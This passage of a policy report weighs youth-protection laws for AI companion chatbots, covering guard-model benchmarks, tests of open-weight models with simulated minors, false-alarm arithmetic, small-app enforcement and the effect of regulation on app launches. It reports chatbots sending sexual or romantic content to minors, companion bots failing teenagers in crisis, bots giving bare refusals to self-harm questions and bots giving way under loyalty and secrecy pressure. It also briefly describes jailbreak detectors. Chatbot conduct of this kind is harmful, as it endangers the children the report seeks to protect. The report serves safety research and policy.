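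In OpenAI's own tests, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5 with reasoning at applying several policies at once, but did slightly worse than GPT-5 on a public set of toxic chat messages. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI's own systems use small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as self-harm, which a reasoning model then examines. A small firm could copy this arrangement.

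A firm does not have to write every policy itself. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six free policies written for gpt-oss-safeguard:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

The policy on romantic roleplay is the most useful for Leo. But none of the six policies is specifically about self-harm, excessive flattery or emotional reliance on the chatbot, all of which Adam's Law covers. One of OpenAI's outside advisers, everyone.ai, has written a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI calls its own policies a starting point, and the announcement includes no test results for them.

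The best independent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Its test of user messages used 1,100 harmful examples in 11 categories, including self-harm and harm to minors, and 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, a free guard model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of the harmful messages and flagged none of the harmless ones, taking about 0.2 seconds per message. The much larger gpt-oss-120b, a general model prompted to judge each message, did about as well but took 0.7 seconds.

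Guard models are also getting smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters. It scored within 1.7 points of the best model at spotting harmful prompts, on a 100-point scale that combines misses and false alarms.

Running costs depend on whether the firm's server handles messages one at a time or in batches. Waibl and colleagues put Qwen3Guard's cost at about 13 cents per 1,000 user messages when messages are handled singly, and less than half a cent in batches. If each of Leo's 8,000 users has two conversations a day with 20 messages from each side, checking both sides would cost roughly $2,100 a month one message at a time, or about $150 in batches.

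These accuracy figures probably overstate how well a guard model would work for Leo's users. The researchers left out borderline messages, which would include a teenager's hint that life is pointless. They also didn't test attacks spread over several turns. A guard model that checks each message separately could miss a danger that is clear only from earlier messages, so the firm should give it the recent conversation as well.

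Leo's owners should also be careful with jailbreak detectors, which are products that look for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Every specialised detector in the study wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One caught 95% of the attacks but flagged 82% of those harmless requests. Leo only does roleplay, which is a common jailbreak technique, so such a detector might interrupt its conversations constantly.

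### How open-weight models respond to simulated minors

For ethical reasons, researchers rarely test chatbots on real children in distress. Instead, they write messages that a child might send, or instruct another model to play the child. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), for example, used simulated children in four age bands and prompted the older ones to type in lowercase with internet slang. Another model usually grades the chatbot's answers.

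Single-message tests no longer separate good models from bad ones on the most obvious dangers. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) ran a short set of test prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders many times on several models. The open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave 2,000 answers, all of them safe. Harder tests check whether an answer suits a child, or continue the conversation over several turns.

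Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested ten open-weight and three closed models on 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. A judge model gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support and sensible boundaries. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no sign that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. About 88% of the answers were unsuited to a child's stage of development.
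- When the question implied that a child was asking, scores rose by 0.89 points on average.
- When the system prompt stated the child's age range in one sentence, scores were 1.67 points higher than with no cue. Every model scored above 3.8, and the open-weight Qwen-3.6-27B reached 4.98.

Adding one sentence therefore helped a great deal, but an operator can add it only if it knows that the user is a child. An operator that avoids learning its users' ages also loses the easiest way to improve its chatbot's answers.

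Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a similar effect across a wider range of ages and risks. The tests used KORA's free benchmark, in which one model plays a child and another grades the conversation. Models failed nearly half the scenarios on average. Those from Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, had a median score of 13%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's and 75% for Anthropic's. Every model improved when told the child's age, by 26 points on average, but the gain was only 14 points for psychological and emotional safety, the area that matters most for a companion.

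Arif and colleagues also ran five-turn conversations with a simulated child who kept asking follow-up questions. Stating the child's age raised the models' scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell over the conversation. Small models such as Llama-3.2-3B declined the most, mainly because they gave more stock refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase. But a stock refusal is a bad answer for a child in distress, and around 84% of the answers about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance.

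Leo's users are teenagers, and the closest test for that age group is Chinese. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. It graded answers from −2 (clearly enabling a risk) to +2 (safe and helpful). The models did worst when a teenager was going to meet online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. On those 15 items, 79% of the scores were negative, and every model had a negative score on at least nine of them.

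In the four-turn conversations, relational pressure was the hardest pattern for the models. The simulated teenager first builds a relationship with the chatbot and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. About 70% of these conversations scored below zero, including six out of ten for the model that did best in the four-turn test overall. A companion like Leo exists to build a relationship, so it will face this pressure every day, while most assistants will face it only occasionally.

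Adam's Law addresses part of this problem by requiring operators to have controls against the gradual weakening of their safety measures before turning on lasting memory by default for users aged 16 or 17. The law gives limits on multi-turn conversations as an example of such a control.

All these scores depend on the judge. A person regraded 150 of the Chinese results and agreed with the judge model on 73% of them. The judge model was harsher in 38 of the 40 disagreements, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower. People also disagree with each other. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models failed between 2% and 58% of child-safety prompts, and two parents who judged the same answers agreed 78% of the time.

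The models in these comparisons also came straight from their developers. Leo's owners fine-tuned their model, so they would need to rerun the tests on Leo.

### Fine-tuning for safety, and testing the result

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Arif and colleagues collected answers from six strong models, had a judge model criticise them, and kept revised versions that earned full marks. They used about 22,000 of these to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Three human reviewers compared its answers with those of the much larger Qwen-3.6-27B on 90 questions. Each reviewer preferred the small model more often, on 53 to 56 questions, compared with 27 to 37 for Qwen.

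This is encouraging for small firms, because a model with 8 billion parameters is cheap to run. But the fine-tuned model answers children's questions as a careful assistant, and nobody has shown that the improvement would last after further training on a space pilot's banter. Leo's owners could add safe answers in the pilot's voice to their training data, but they would have to test whether this worked.

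A small deployer can test its app with KORA, a free child-safety benchmark, though it must pay for the models that play the child and grade the answers. Herlin estimates in *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* that a developer can connect an app to the benchmark in under an hour. The app maker MyDD.ai scored 88.3% overall and more than 95% on sexual content, but only 61.9% on risks to children's development, which it had not tested systematically. Another app maker, Pebble, switched model providers after seeing its results, then rewrote its system prompt and ran the test again.

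Leo's owners could use these tests for the risk assessment that Adam's Law requires. But they would struggle to justify relying only on public tests for a companion, because the available tests last a few turns and emotional dependence may take weeks to develop. They could sensibly add a set of long conversations in Leo's own style, with one of the owners reading a sample of the results.

An auditor would need to read an app's conversations as well as review its filters, policies and parental controls. In KORA's test of 11 apps, the apps looked safer in a review of those features than in their conversations, and 47% of the 1,144 simulated conversations failed.

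None of these studies measured how much a guard model improves an open-weight chatbot's conversations with minors. The evidence for using one comes from tests of guard models in isolation, and those tests measured false alarms on messages far simpler than the ones a teenager sends to Leo.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate guard model produces mostly false alarms when the danger it screens for is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 conversations show a risk of self-harm, and that a guard model flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 19 conversations and wrongly flag about 200.

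The guard model flags 19 of the 20 conversations (20 × 0.95) and about 200 of the other 9,980 (9,980 × 0.02). That makes about 219 alerts, of which about 9% are correct.

The share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The last row of the table shows the result if a slower model or a person checks every alert, keeping 90% of the real ones and dismissing 90% of the false ones.

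| For 10,000 conversations, 20 with a real risk | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false-alarm rate | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.2% false-alarm rate | 19 | 1 | 20 | 49% |
| 2% rate, then a check of every alert | 17 | 3 | 20 | 46% |

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless messages in the study by Waibl and colleagues, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are no longer a problem. A guard model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag none in a sample of 300 about one time in twenty. The harmless messages were also unambiguous, whereas teenagers joke about dying of embarrassment and write song lyrics about despair. Conversations also contain many messages, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

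The firm can reduce false alarms by making the guard model less sensitive, but then it will miss more children in danger. No setting avoids both errors, so what the app does with each alert matters more.

### Crisis messages, parents and a team of two

Showing a crisis message by mistake does little harm. If Leo's 500 minor users each have two conversations a day, a 2% false-alarm rate means a typical child sees about one unnecessary message a month. The app can therefore respond to every alert automatically, at any hour, without either owner reading anything. This would also do much to meet Nebraska's requirement to make reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service.

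Notifying a parent is much more serious. The same 500 minors would have 30,000 conversations a month and produce about 57 real alerts and 600 false ones. If the app notified a parent each time, the average family would receive more than one false warning a month. Many parents would soon stop believing the warnings. Some would confront a child who had only been joking, and the child might move to an app that sends no alerts.

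Adam's Law does not require the firm to tell a parent about every alert. Its duty to notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line applies only once the firm has determined that the danger of suicide or self-harm is both credible and imminent. An alert that is correct 9% of the time is a poor basis for that determination. Leo's owners could put a button that calls 988, the US crisis line, in every crisis message, which would provide the direct connection even without that determination. If they later learned that a child had seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with Leo, they would still have to notify a parent where practicable.

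The law also tells operators not to notify a parent when doing so risks serious harm to the child, for example because the parent is abusive. Software is unlikely to judge this well. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might have been the one hurting them. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. A person should therefore read the conversation before the firm contacts a parent.

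At five minutes each, reading all 657 alerts a month would take the two owners about 55 hours, which is too long alongside their other work. If a slower guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard performed the second check in the table, they would have about 111 alerts to read, which would take just over nine hours. But the system would then miss about nine real cases a month instead of three. The app should therefore show the crisis message after the first alert and use the second check only to decide which conversations the owners read.

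Neither arrangement gives the firm someone on duty overnight. Two people would each have to work 84 hours a week to cover every hour, so a child in immediate danger will often have only the automatic message and the crisis line. The firm could pay an outside moderation service to cover the nights, or close Leo to minors after a certain hour.

Collecting alerts that nobody reads also creates a legal risk. The Raine family's complaint relies partly on the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged, and a family suing Leo's owners could make the same argument from a log of unread warnings. Running no guard model would avoid creating that log, but the firm would then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures. A written rule about which alerts the owners read, and how soon, would be easier to defend than either approach.

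## Where minors are harmed and whom regulators can reach

A careful alert system protects only the children who use Leo. Most American teenagers use ChatGPT and far fewer use a companion app, so a law on small companion apps would cover only a small part of minors' chatbot use. It could still prevent much of the harm if those apps are more dangerous than ChatGPT. The arguments for lighter duties on small operators and against open weights both depend on where minors are harmed.

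### Which chatbots minors use

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 which of six chatbots, none of them a small app, they had ever used. ChatGPT came first with 59%, followed by Google's Gemini with 23% and Meta AI with 20%. Only 9% had used Character.AI, but use was twice as common in households earning under $75,000 a year (14%) as in richer ones (7%).

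*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) uses device records instead of survey answers. The records came from Aura, a parental monitoring app, on the phones and tablets of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. Australian figures come from *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), a report by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety that includes a survey of 1,950 children.

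| Share who had used it | Faverio and Sidoti, US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Maheux and colleagues, US, ages 4–17, September 2024 to April 2025 | eSafety, Australia, ages 10–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 25% | Not given |
| Character.AI | 9% | 2.0% | 5% |
| PolyBuzz | Not asked | 2.7% | Not given |
| Chai | Not asked | 0.4% | 1% |
| Other companion apps | Not asked | Talkie 0.9%, SpicyChat 0.3%, Linky 0.2%, Museland 0.2% | Chub AI 0.4%, Nomi 0.3% |

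The device figures are lower partly because they include young children and leave out websites. They also show that Character.AI, the company most families have sued over companion chatbots, had less than a third of the companion-app users in the sample. PolyBuzz had more, and the five smaller apps together had almost as many. (A child who used two apps counts twice in this sum.)

An app like Leo would be missing from all three columns. Maheux and colleagues included new or little-used apps only if they had at least 1,000 reviews. According to Futurism's *Kid Vicious*, Aura has identified more than 250 chatbot apps and platforms in app stores, most of which only ask children to tick a box confirming they are 13.

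People debating these laws often cite a much higher figure. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported in July 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. That includes teenagers who used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion, so it doesn't show that most teenagers use companion apps.

Many users are also younger than the rules allow. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one.

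### What children type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) examined what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. A language model sorted each child's daily typing in each app into themes, and the researchers checked its labels against a sample that people had coded.

About 62% of these daily records included ordinary uses such as homework or looking something up. Sexual role-play appeared in 15% of records, and 16% of the children had typed it at least once. It was more common at younger ages, appearing in 11% to 19% of records for children under 12 and at most 8% for those aged 16 and 17. This comparison is rough because some recorded ages are probably wrong, and parents may choose to monitor younger children they already worry about.

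The study also gives minimum counts for ChatGPT, which help to separate emotional reliance from romance.

| What the child did | Children who did it in any app | Children who did it on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sought support for sadness, worry or loneliness | 417 | More than 250 |
| Chatted as if with a friend | 852 | More than 450 |
| Took part in romantic role-play | 497 | More than 100 |

At least 60% of the children who sought support from a chatbot for feeling low used ChatGPT, as did at least 20% of those who role-played romance. Romantic and sexual role-play was common on companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai. A law limited to companion apps would therefore cover much of the romantic role-play but miss many of the children seeking support.

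The researchers saw only the children's side of the conversation, so they could not tell whether the chatbot refused, played along or raised the subject itself.

### How chatbots respond to minors

Companion apps do worse than general chatbots when a teenager is in crisis. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 heavily visited chatbots. On each of them, a researcher played three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one using drugs. Two paediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

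| | 15 companion chatbots | 10 general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | 22% of conversations | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Had any age check, including typing a birth date | 5 of 15 | 4 of 10 |

The study left out pornographic sites, so it probably flatters companion apps as a group.

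Large companies have also failed tests for sexual and romantic content. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a parents' advocacy group, tested Character.AI with accounts registered as children. A chatbot playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a supposed 12-year-old. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation in which testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds had hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots. Some of the conversations turned sexual.

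Meta called the Journal's testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's replies to minors over 30 days, or one reply in 5,000. If such replies were spread evenly, a teenager who received 20 replies a day would have about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one in a month. They probably cluster in a few conversations, so fewer teenagers would see one, but those who did would see more.

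Telling a chatbot one's age does not always stop sexual content. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user describes a character that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Other young users in the study wanted limits on sexual material but objected to losing the creative and emotional uses as well.

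Researchers have mostly used child accounts to test the services that most children use. Torney told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that Common Sense Media had tested "leading platforms" this way. The evidence on smaller apps comes mainly from regulators, journalists and app-store listings.

### What is known about the smaller apps

eSafety required four companion services to answer questions about their safety measures between July and September 2025. None had a reliable age check. They relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age. The companies supplied the answers themselves, so the real picture may be worse.

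| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | None dedicated |
| Models that outsiders had fine-tuned and shared online | 15% | None | 17% | All |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |

Chai's answer is striking because the company had added a crisis message after the death of the Belgian man who used its app. Chub AI is the closest of the four to Leo. It had further altered 56% of its models itself, and it did not check users' messages for self-harm. Its weak safeguards came from the operator's choices as well as the models, since a firm can check messages whatever model it runs.

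A large company can also depend on other people's models. Outsiders had trained about two-thirds of the models Character.AI used, though the model figures don't measure how many conversations each model handled, and some of those models may have been closed.

Some operators are much smaller than any of these. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion sites and found that many asked users only to tick a box as proof of age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Noé Campo built the site Seewa AI alone in three weeks, and by the time of his interview it had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. He could read every conversation, although the site told users that their chats were private.

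Minh Luong, who also worked alone, said OpenCharacter had reached 100,000 users. The site let users connect their own models, including open ones without guardrails. He told the Bureau that most chats were romantic or sexual and that his users were rather young, but the site collected no age data. Rudolf Fancsiki runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, and they read flagged content themselves. These operators vary too much for staff size to indicate how carefully a chatbot is run.

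App stores do not reliably sort companion apps by age either. An analysis of 4,346 companion apps, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, found more than 1,000 iPhone listings rated for ages 4 and over, many with romantic names. Apps rated 17 and over made up 49% of the iPhone listings but received 81% of all user ratings. The mislabeled apps are therefore mostly less popular ones.

### Sexual images of children

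The link between open weights and harm is clearest for sexual images of children. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues ranked altered open-weight models as the most common tools for making these images, but they gave no count of images, so the ranking does not show how much of the problem would remain without those models.

Some companion services have confirmed user reports of material that sexually exploits children. According to eSafety, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 such reports between July and September 2025, Chub AI 47 (all about drawings), Chai 8 and Nomi 2. The figures cover text as well as images, and they partly reflect how many people use each service and report material. A service with few users and no safety staff could have a serious problem despite a low count.

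Minors also make some of these images. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, a national survey in the United States, found that a significant share of adolescents had used AI to create sexualised images, including with apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Most of them seemed to be experimenting rather than doing it regularly. An undressing app has an operator whom the state can pursue, whichever model the app uses. When someone generates images on a home computer, there is no operator to pursue, but criminal law can still apply to that person.

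### Why lawsuits undercount small apps

The lawsuits over harm to young users that this evidence covers are all against large companies.

| Type of defendant | Lawsuits over young users |
|---|---|
| Large general chatbot | At least two against OpenAI, over Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey |
| Large companion service | At least five against Character.AI: Megan Garcia's and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas |
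| Small companion app | None among the cases that Nhando describes |

Nhando presents her cases as a selection, and the totals are higher. The founder of one law firm told the Bureau that the firm had about 50 active clients over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, though some may be adults.

The empty row is little evidence of whether small apps are safe. Roughly 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so Pew's 9% means about 1.9 million teenagers had tried Character.AI. Five lawsuits is about one for every 380,000 of them. A thousand apps like Leo, with 500 minors each, would have 500,000 minors in total and, at the same rate, would face one or two lawsuits between them. If they were five times as dangerous, they would face six or seven, and more than 990 of the firms would still never have been sued.

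Families also have to find out what happened. Torney testified that about 7 in 10 teenagers report using chatbots, but only 37% of parents know that their own teenager does. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something unsuitable, and only a third of those children told a trusted adult.

A lawsuit needs evidence and an identifiable defendant who can pay damages. The Raine family could cite OpenAI's log of flagged messages, but a small site may flag nothing or delete its logs. Few lawyers would take a case against a business that earns $100 a month, and a family may be unable to identify an anonymous operator.

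### What regulators have achieved

Australia's dealings with the four companion services show what a regulator can get from foreign companies without a fine. Its notices only demanded information, but each company changed something:

- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat for those under 18.
- Chai ended free access in Australia and now requires a subscription.
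- Nomi promised further age checks.
- Chub AI blocked Australian users.

eSafety's report dates Chub AI's block to 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notices went out, so the regulator's earlier contact with the company may have been enough. Australia has since gained stronger powers. eSafety says that codes now in force require companion chatbots either to prevent sexually explicit output or to check ages. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

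Chub AI's block may not keep out determined teenagers. The site had earlier advised Australians who searched for certain characters to use a VPN, which makes a user seem to be in another country. A paid subscription does not verify age either, since a teenager may have access to a bank card.

Pressure on a large company can also send its users to smaller ones. After Character.AI barred minors from chatting with its characters, teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives. Dennis Colley, who launched the site HereHaven from Canada, told the Bureau that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and said his core users were 16 to 25. This is a reason to supervise small apps too, but it doesn't prove that the ban backfired, because nobody has measured how many teenagers moved or whether they came to more harm.

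Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is investigating one of the larger companion services over its age checks. Ofcom may be able to act when a chatbot encourages self-harm or sends pornography to a child. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Bureau that addictive or manipulative design is not illegal under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament did not write with AI in mind.

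Most of the American state laws have yet to take effect, so they have no enforcement record.

### Foreign operators, anonymous sites and home computers

State laws may apply even to small deployers abroad. If Californians used Seewa AI, Campo, who is in Paris, would probably be an operator under California's SB 243, even with only 400 users. But collecting a penalty from him would probably require the help of a French court, and his business's yearly income would hardly cover the cost of the paperwork.

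| Who offers the chatbot | Do the state laws apply? | What a regulator can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| A large company with American offices | Yes | Sue, collect penalties and enforce a court order |
| A small American firm | Yes | Order it to change or close, though it may have little money to pay |
| A named developer abroad | Usually, if people in the state use the chatbot | Press for a local block, or ask the app store or host to act |
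| An anonymous website | Usually, if people in the state use it | Find the operator through its host or payment company, or get the service cut off |
| Nobody, because the user runs a downloaded model | No | Nothing under the chatbot laws |

The operators in the middle rows depend on other companies. A site that charges for subscriptions needs a payment company, and a phone app needs a store, so a commercial operator is easier to stop than one that gives its chatbot away.

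New laws can't reach the cases in the last row either, because duties on model developers could improve later releases but not the copies already on private disks. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users are also teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

Aura's records do not count these users either, because they cover listed apps on phones and tablets. For now, running a companion at home probably takes more equipment and patience than most children have, so they are more likely to use a free, easy website. That could change as small models improve and phones become able to run them.

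## Whether youth-protection duties reduce market entry

A law that applies only to people who offer chatbots to the public may discourage some of them from doing so. EFF predicts that the GUARD Act would push out smaller developers, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance. Neither forecast includes data on how many firms would close or never start.

Direct evidence is scarce because the state laws are so new. New York's and California's are about a year old, and most of the others start in 2027. No published study appears to have measured entry, exit or investment in companion apps under any of these laws. Even a good study of the first year of California's SB 243 would reveal little about the effects of Adam's Law, because SB 243 requires fairly little of operators.

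Such a study would also have to decide what counts as an exit, because closing is only one of several ways to respond to a law.

| Response | Example | Would a count of available apps show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the service | A volunteer shuts a small forum | Yes |
| Block one place | Chub AI in Australia | Only if someone checks access from that place |
| Exclude minors | Character.AI | No |
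| Remove a feature | Chinese companies that retired user-made companions | No |
| Never launch | A developer who abandons a chatbot like Leo | Only as a fall in the number of new apps |

Excluding minors is probably the most common response, since it removes most duties under Adam's Law. A fourteen-year-old then loses access just as if the app had closed, even though it remains in the store.

### Withdrawals in China

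The closest direct evidence comes from China. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and they require notice before a service ends.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social media site, until 10 August, using 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Before the rules took effect, several major companies restricted or retired the companions that users had created, while other services stayed open with some adjustments. Some users moved to another service. Others tried to rebuild their companions, sometimes with models on their own computers, which took equipment and skill that not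 everyone had.

The withdrawals fit the prediction that strict rules reduce supply, but Yuan and colleagues say they have not shown that the rules caused any company's decision. Competitors under the same rules kept going. The study relies on what users wrote, so it does not count firms that closed or developers who gave up before launching. The companies it describes are large and can drop a risky feature and rely on their other products, whereas Leo's owners have nothing else to sell.

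### How many apps come and go without a new law

Most small apps fail regardless of regulation. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) tracked add-ons for online shops built on Shopify. The median add-on that disappeared had peaked at 8 installations, 15 weeks after launch, and was gone after 68 weeks. Shop tools differ from chatbots, but a hobbyist's companion app probably faces a high risk of failure too. If Leo closed in March 2027, the timing alone would not show that Colorado's law had caused the closure.

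Before the state laws took effect, new companion apps were launching quickly. According to Appetizer Mobile (2025), the analytics company Appfigures counted 337 active companion apps worldwide that were earning money in August 2025, and 128 of them had launched that year. Together they were on course to earn more than $120 million in 2025. But the count left out apps that had already disappeared, as BusinessGhana notes, so it exaggerates the growth. For example, if 128 apps had launched in the same months of 2024 and half had since disappeared, the count would show twice as many launches in 2025 as in 2024, even though the pace had not changed.

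A law could reduce market entry even if the number of new companion apps rose after it began, because new apps of all kinds are increasing. In Apple's App Store, they rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 they rose by 84% from a year earlier, to 235,800, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*. The likely cause is AI tools that write code. If new companion apps had risen by only 40% in that quarter, there would be about 24% fewer of them than if they had kept pace with other apps. Cheaper coding also makes legal work a larger share of the cost of launching an app, so the same law may deter more people than it would have five years ago.

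### Apps after the EU's privacy law

Researchers have much better data on earlier rules for other products. The largest study concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data and covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. They counted an app as exiting in the last quarter in which they saw it. Entry was harder to measure because they often discovered new apps months after launch, so they undercounted new apps in recent quarters. To correct for this, they counted only apps discovered within the same length of time after launch.

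App exits rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 a quarter around the time the law took effect. Over a year, about 1.1 million more apps disappeared than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%. New apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the missing apps included many that would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues infer that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that deters thousands of unpromising apps will also deter some good ones. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from the market.

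The study's weak point is its lack of a good comparison group. Among apps by EU developers, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the law took effect. For developers in six countries outside the EU, the share was between 37.7% and 50%. The authors think the GDPR affected the whole world and rely mainly on the timing. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the same time, and that Apple's store had no similar drop. The number of apps in Apple's store fell by about a tenth over the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

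This criticism weakens the exit figure more than the entry figure. The number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which Google's purge cannot explain. But the fall may partly reflect a long slowdown, since Sensor Tower found that annual launches in Apple's store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024. The GDPR probably reduced entry, but nobody has established by how much.

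A survey of 650 German app developers avoids some of these problems because it asked them directly. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had quit altogether, so these figures may be too low. But people who dislike a law may blame it for a decision they would have made anyway.

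Leo's owners would recognise the costs these developers described, which included legal advice and paperwork. But a companion app can avoid youth-protection duties by excluding minors and still keep its adult users, whereas hardly any app can avoid the GDPR by not using personal data. The GDPR also cut advertising income, which matters less to an app that relies on subscriptions. The 47.2% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of chatbot laws.

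### Children's games and videos after limits on personalisation

Two later studies of children's products have proper comparison groups. Both use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a similar group that the rule did not affect.

In *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, Kircher and Foerderer (2024) studied a rule that Google announced in May 2019. It barred Play Store games aimed at children under 13 from showing advertisements chosen using data about the player. They compared games rated for ages 10 and over, which the rule covered, with games rated 13 and over, which it did not. They matched games of similar type, popularity and age, leaving 2,917 in each group, and followed them until March 2020.

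The covered games were 10.9% more likely to disappear from the store (27.4% did, versus 24.7% of the others) and 16.7% less likely to receive new features in a given month. In a separate comparison of 396 developers, those with at least one covered game became 36.3% less likely to release a new game. The drop in updates was about twice as large as average for newer developers, while the most popular games received more updates than before. Individuals, not companies, published 86% of the games, so many of these developers resemble small deployers. However, the study excluded games with very few ratings, which left out the smallest hobby projects.

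Developers who owned both affected and unaffected games shifted some of their work to the unaffected ones, updating them more often, so the gap between the groups is larger than the loss to players as a whole. The study's estimate that the store lost 65,712 new games a year is also shaky, since it is presumably scaled up from the result for 396 developers.

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines YouTube after its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over a US children's privacy law. From January 2020, YouTube limited personalised advertising and features such as subscriber notifications on videos made for children. The study compared children's channels with others among 5,066 leading American channels. In the published version of the paper, creators of children's videos produced 18% less content and shifted towards other audiences. Their share of original content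 fell by 9%, and views fell by 20%. Both production and viewing became more concentrated in the largest children's channels.

| | Janßen and colleagues | Kircher and Foerderer | Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A law on personal data | A store's rule on advertising to children | A platform's treatment of children's videos |
| Comparison group | None that the law left untouched | Games for slightly older players | Channels not made for children |
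| New products | Down 47.2% | Developers 36.3% less likely to release a game | Not measured |
| Existing products | About 1.1 million extra exits | 10.9% more likely to disappear | 18% less content |
| What probably transfers to chatbots | Legal costs deter small developers | Developers move to older users | Less engaging products lose users, and the largest gain share |
| What probably does not | Nearly every app had to comply | Much of the effect came from lost advertising income | YouTube itself limited the personalised features |

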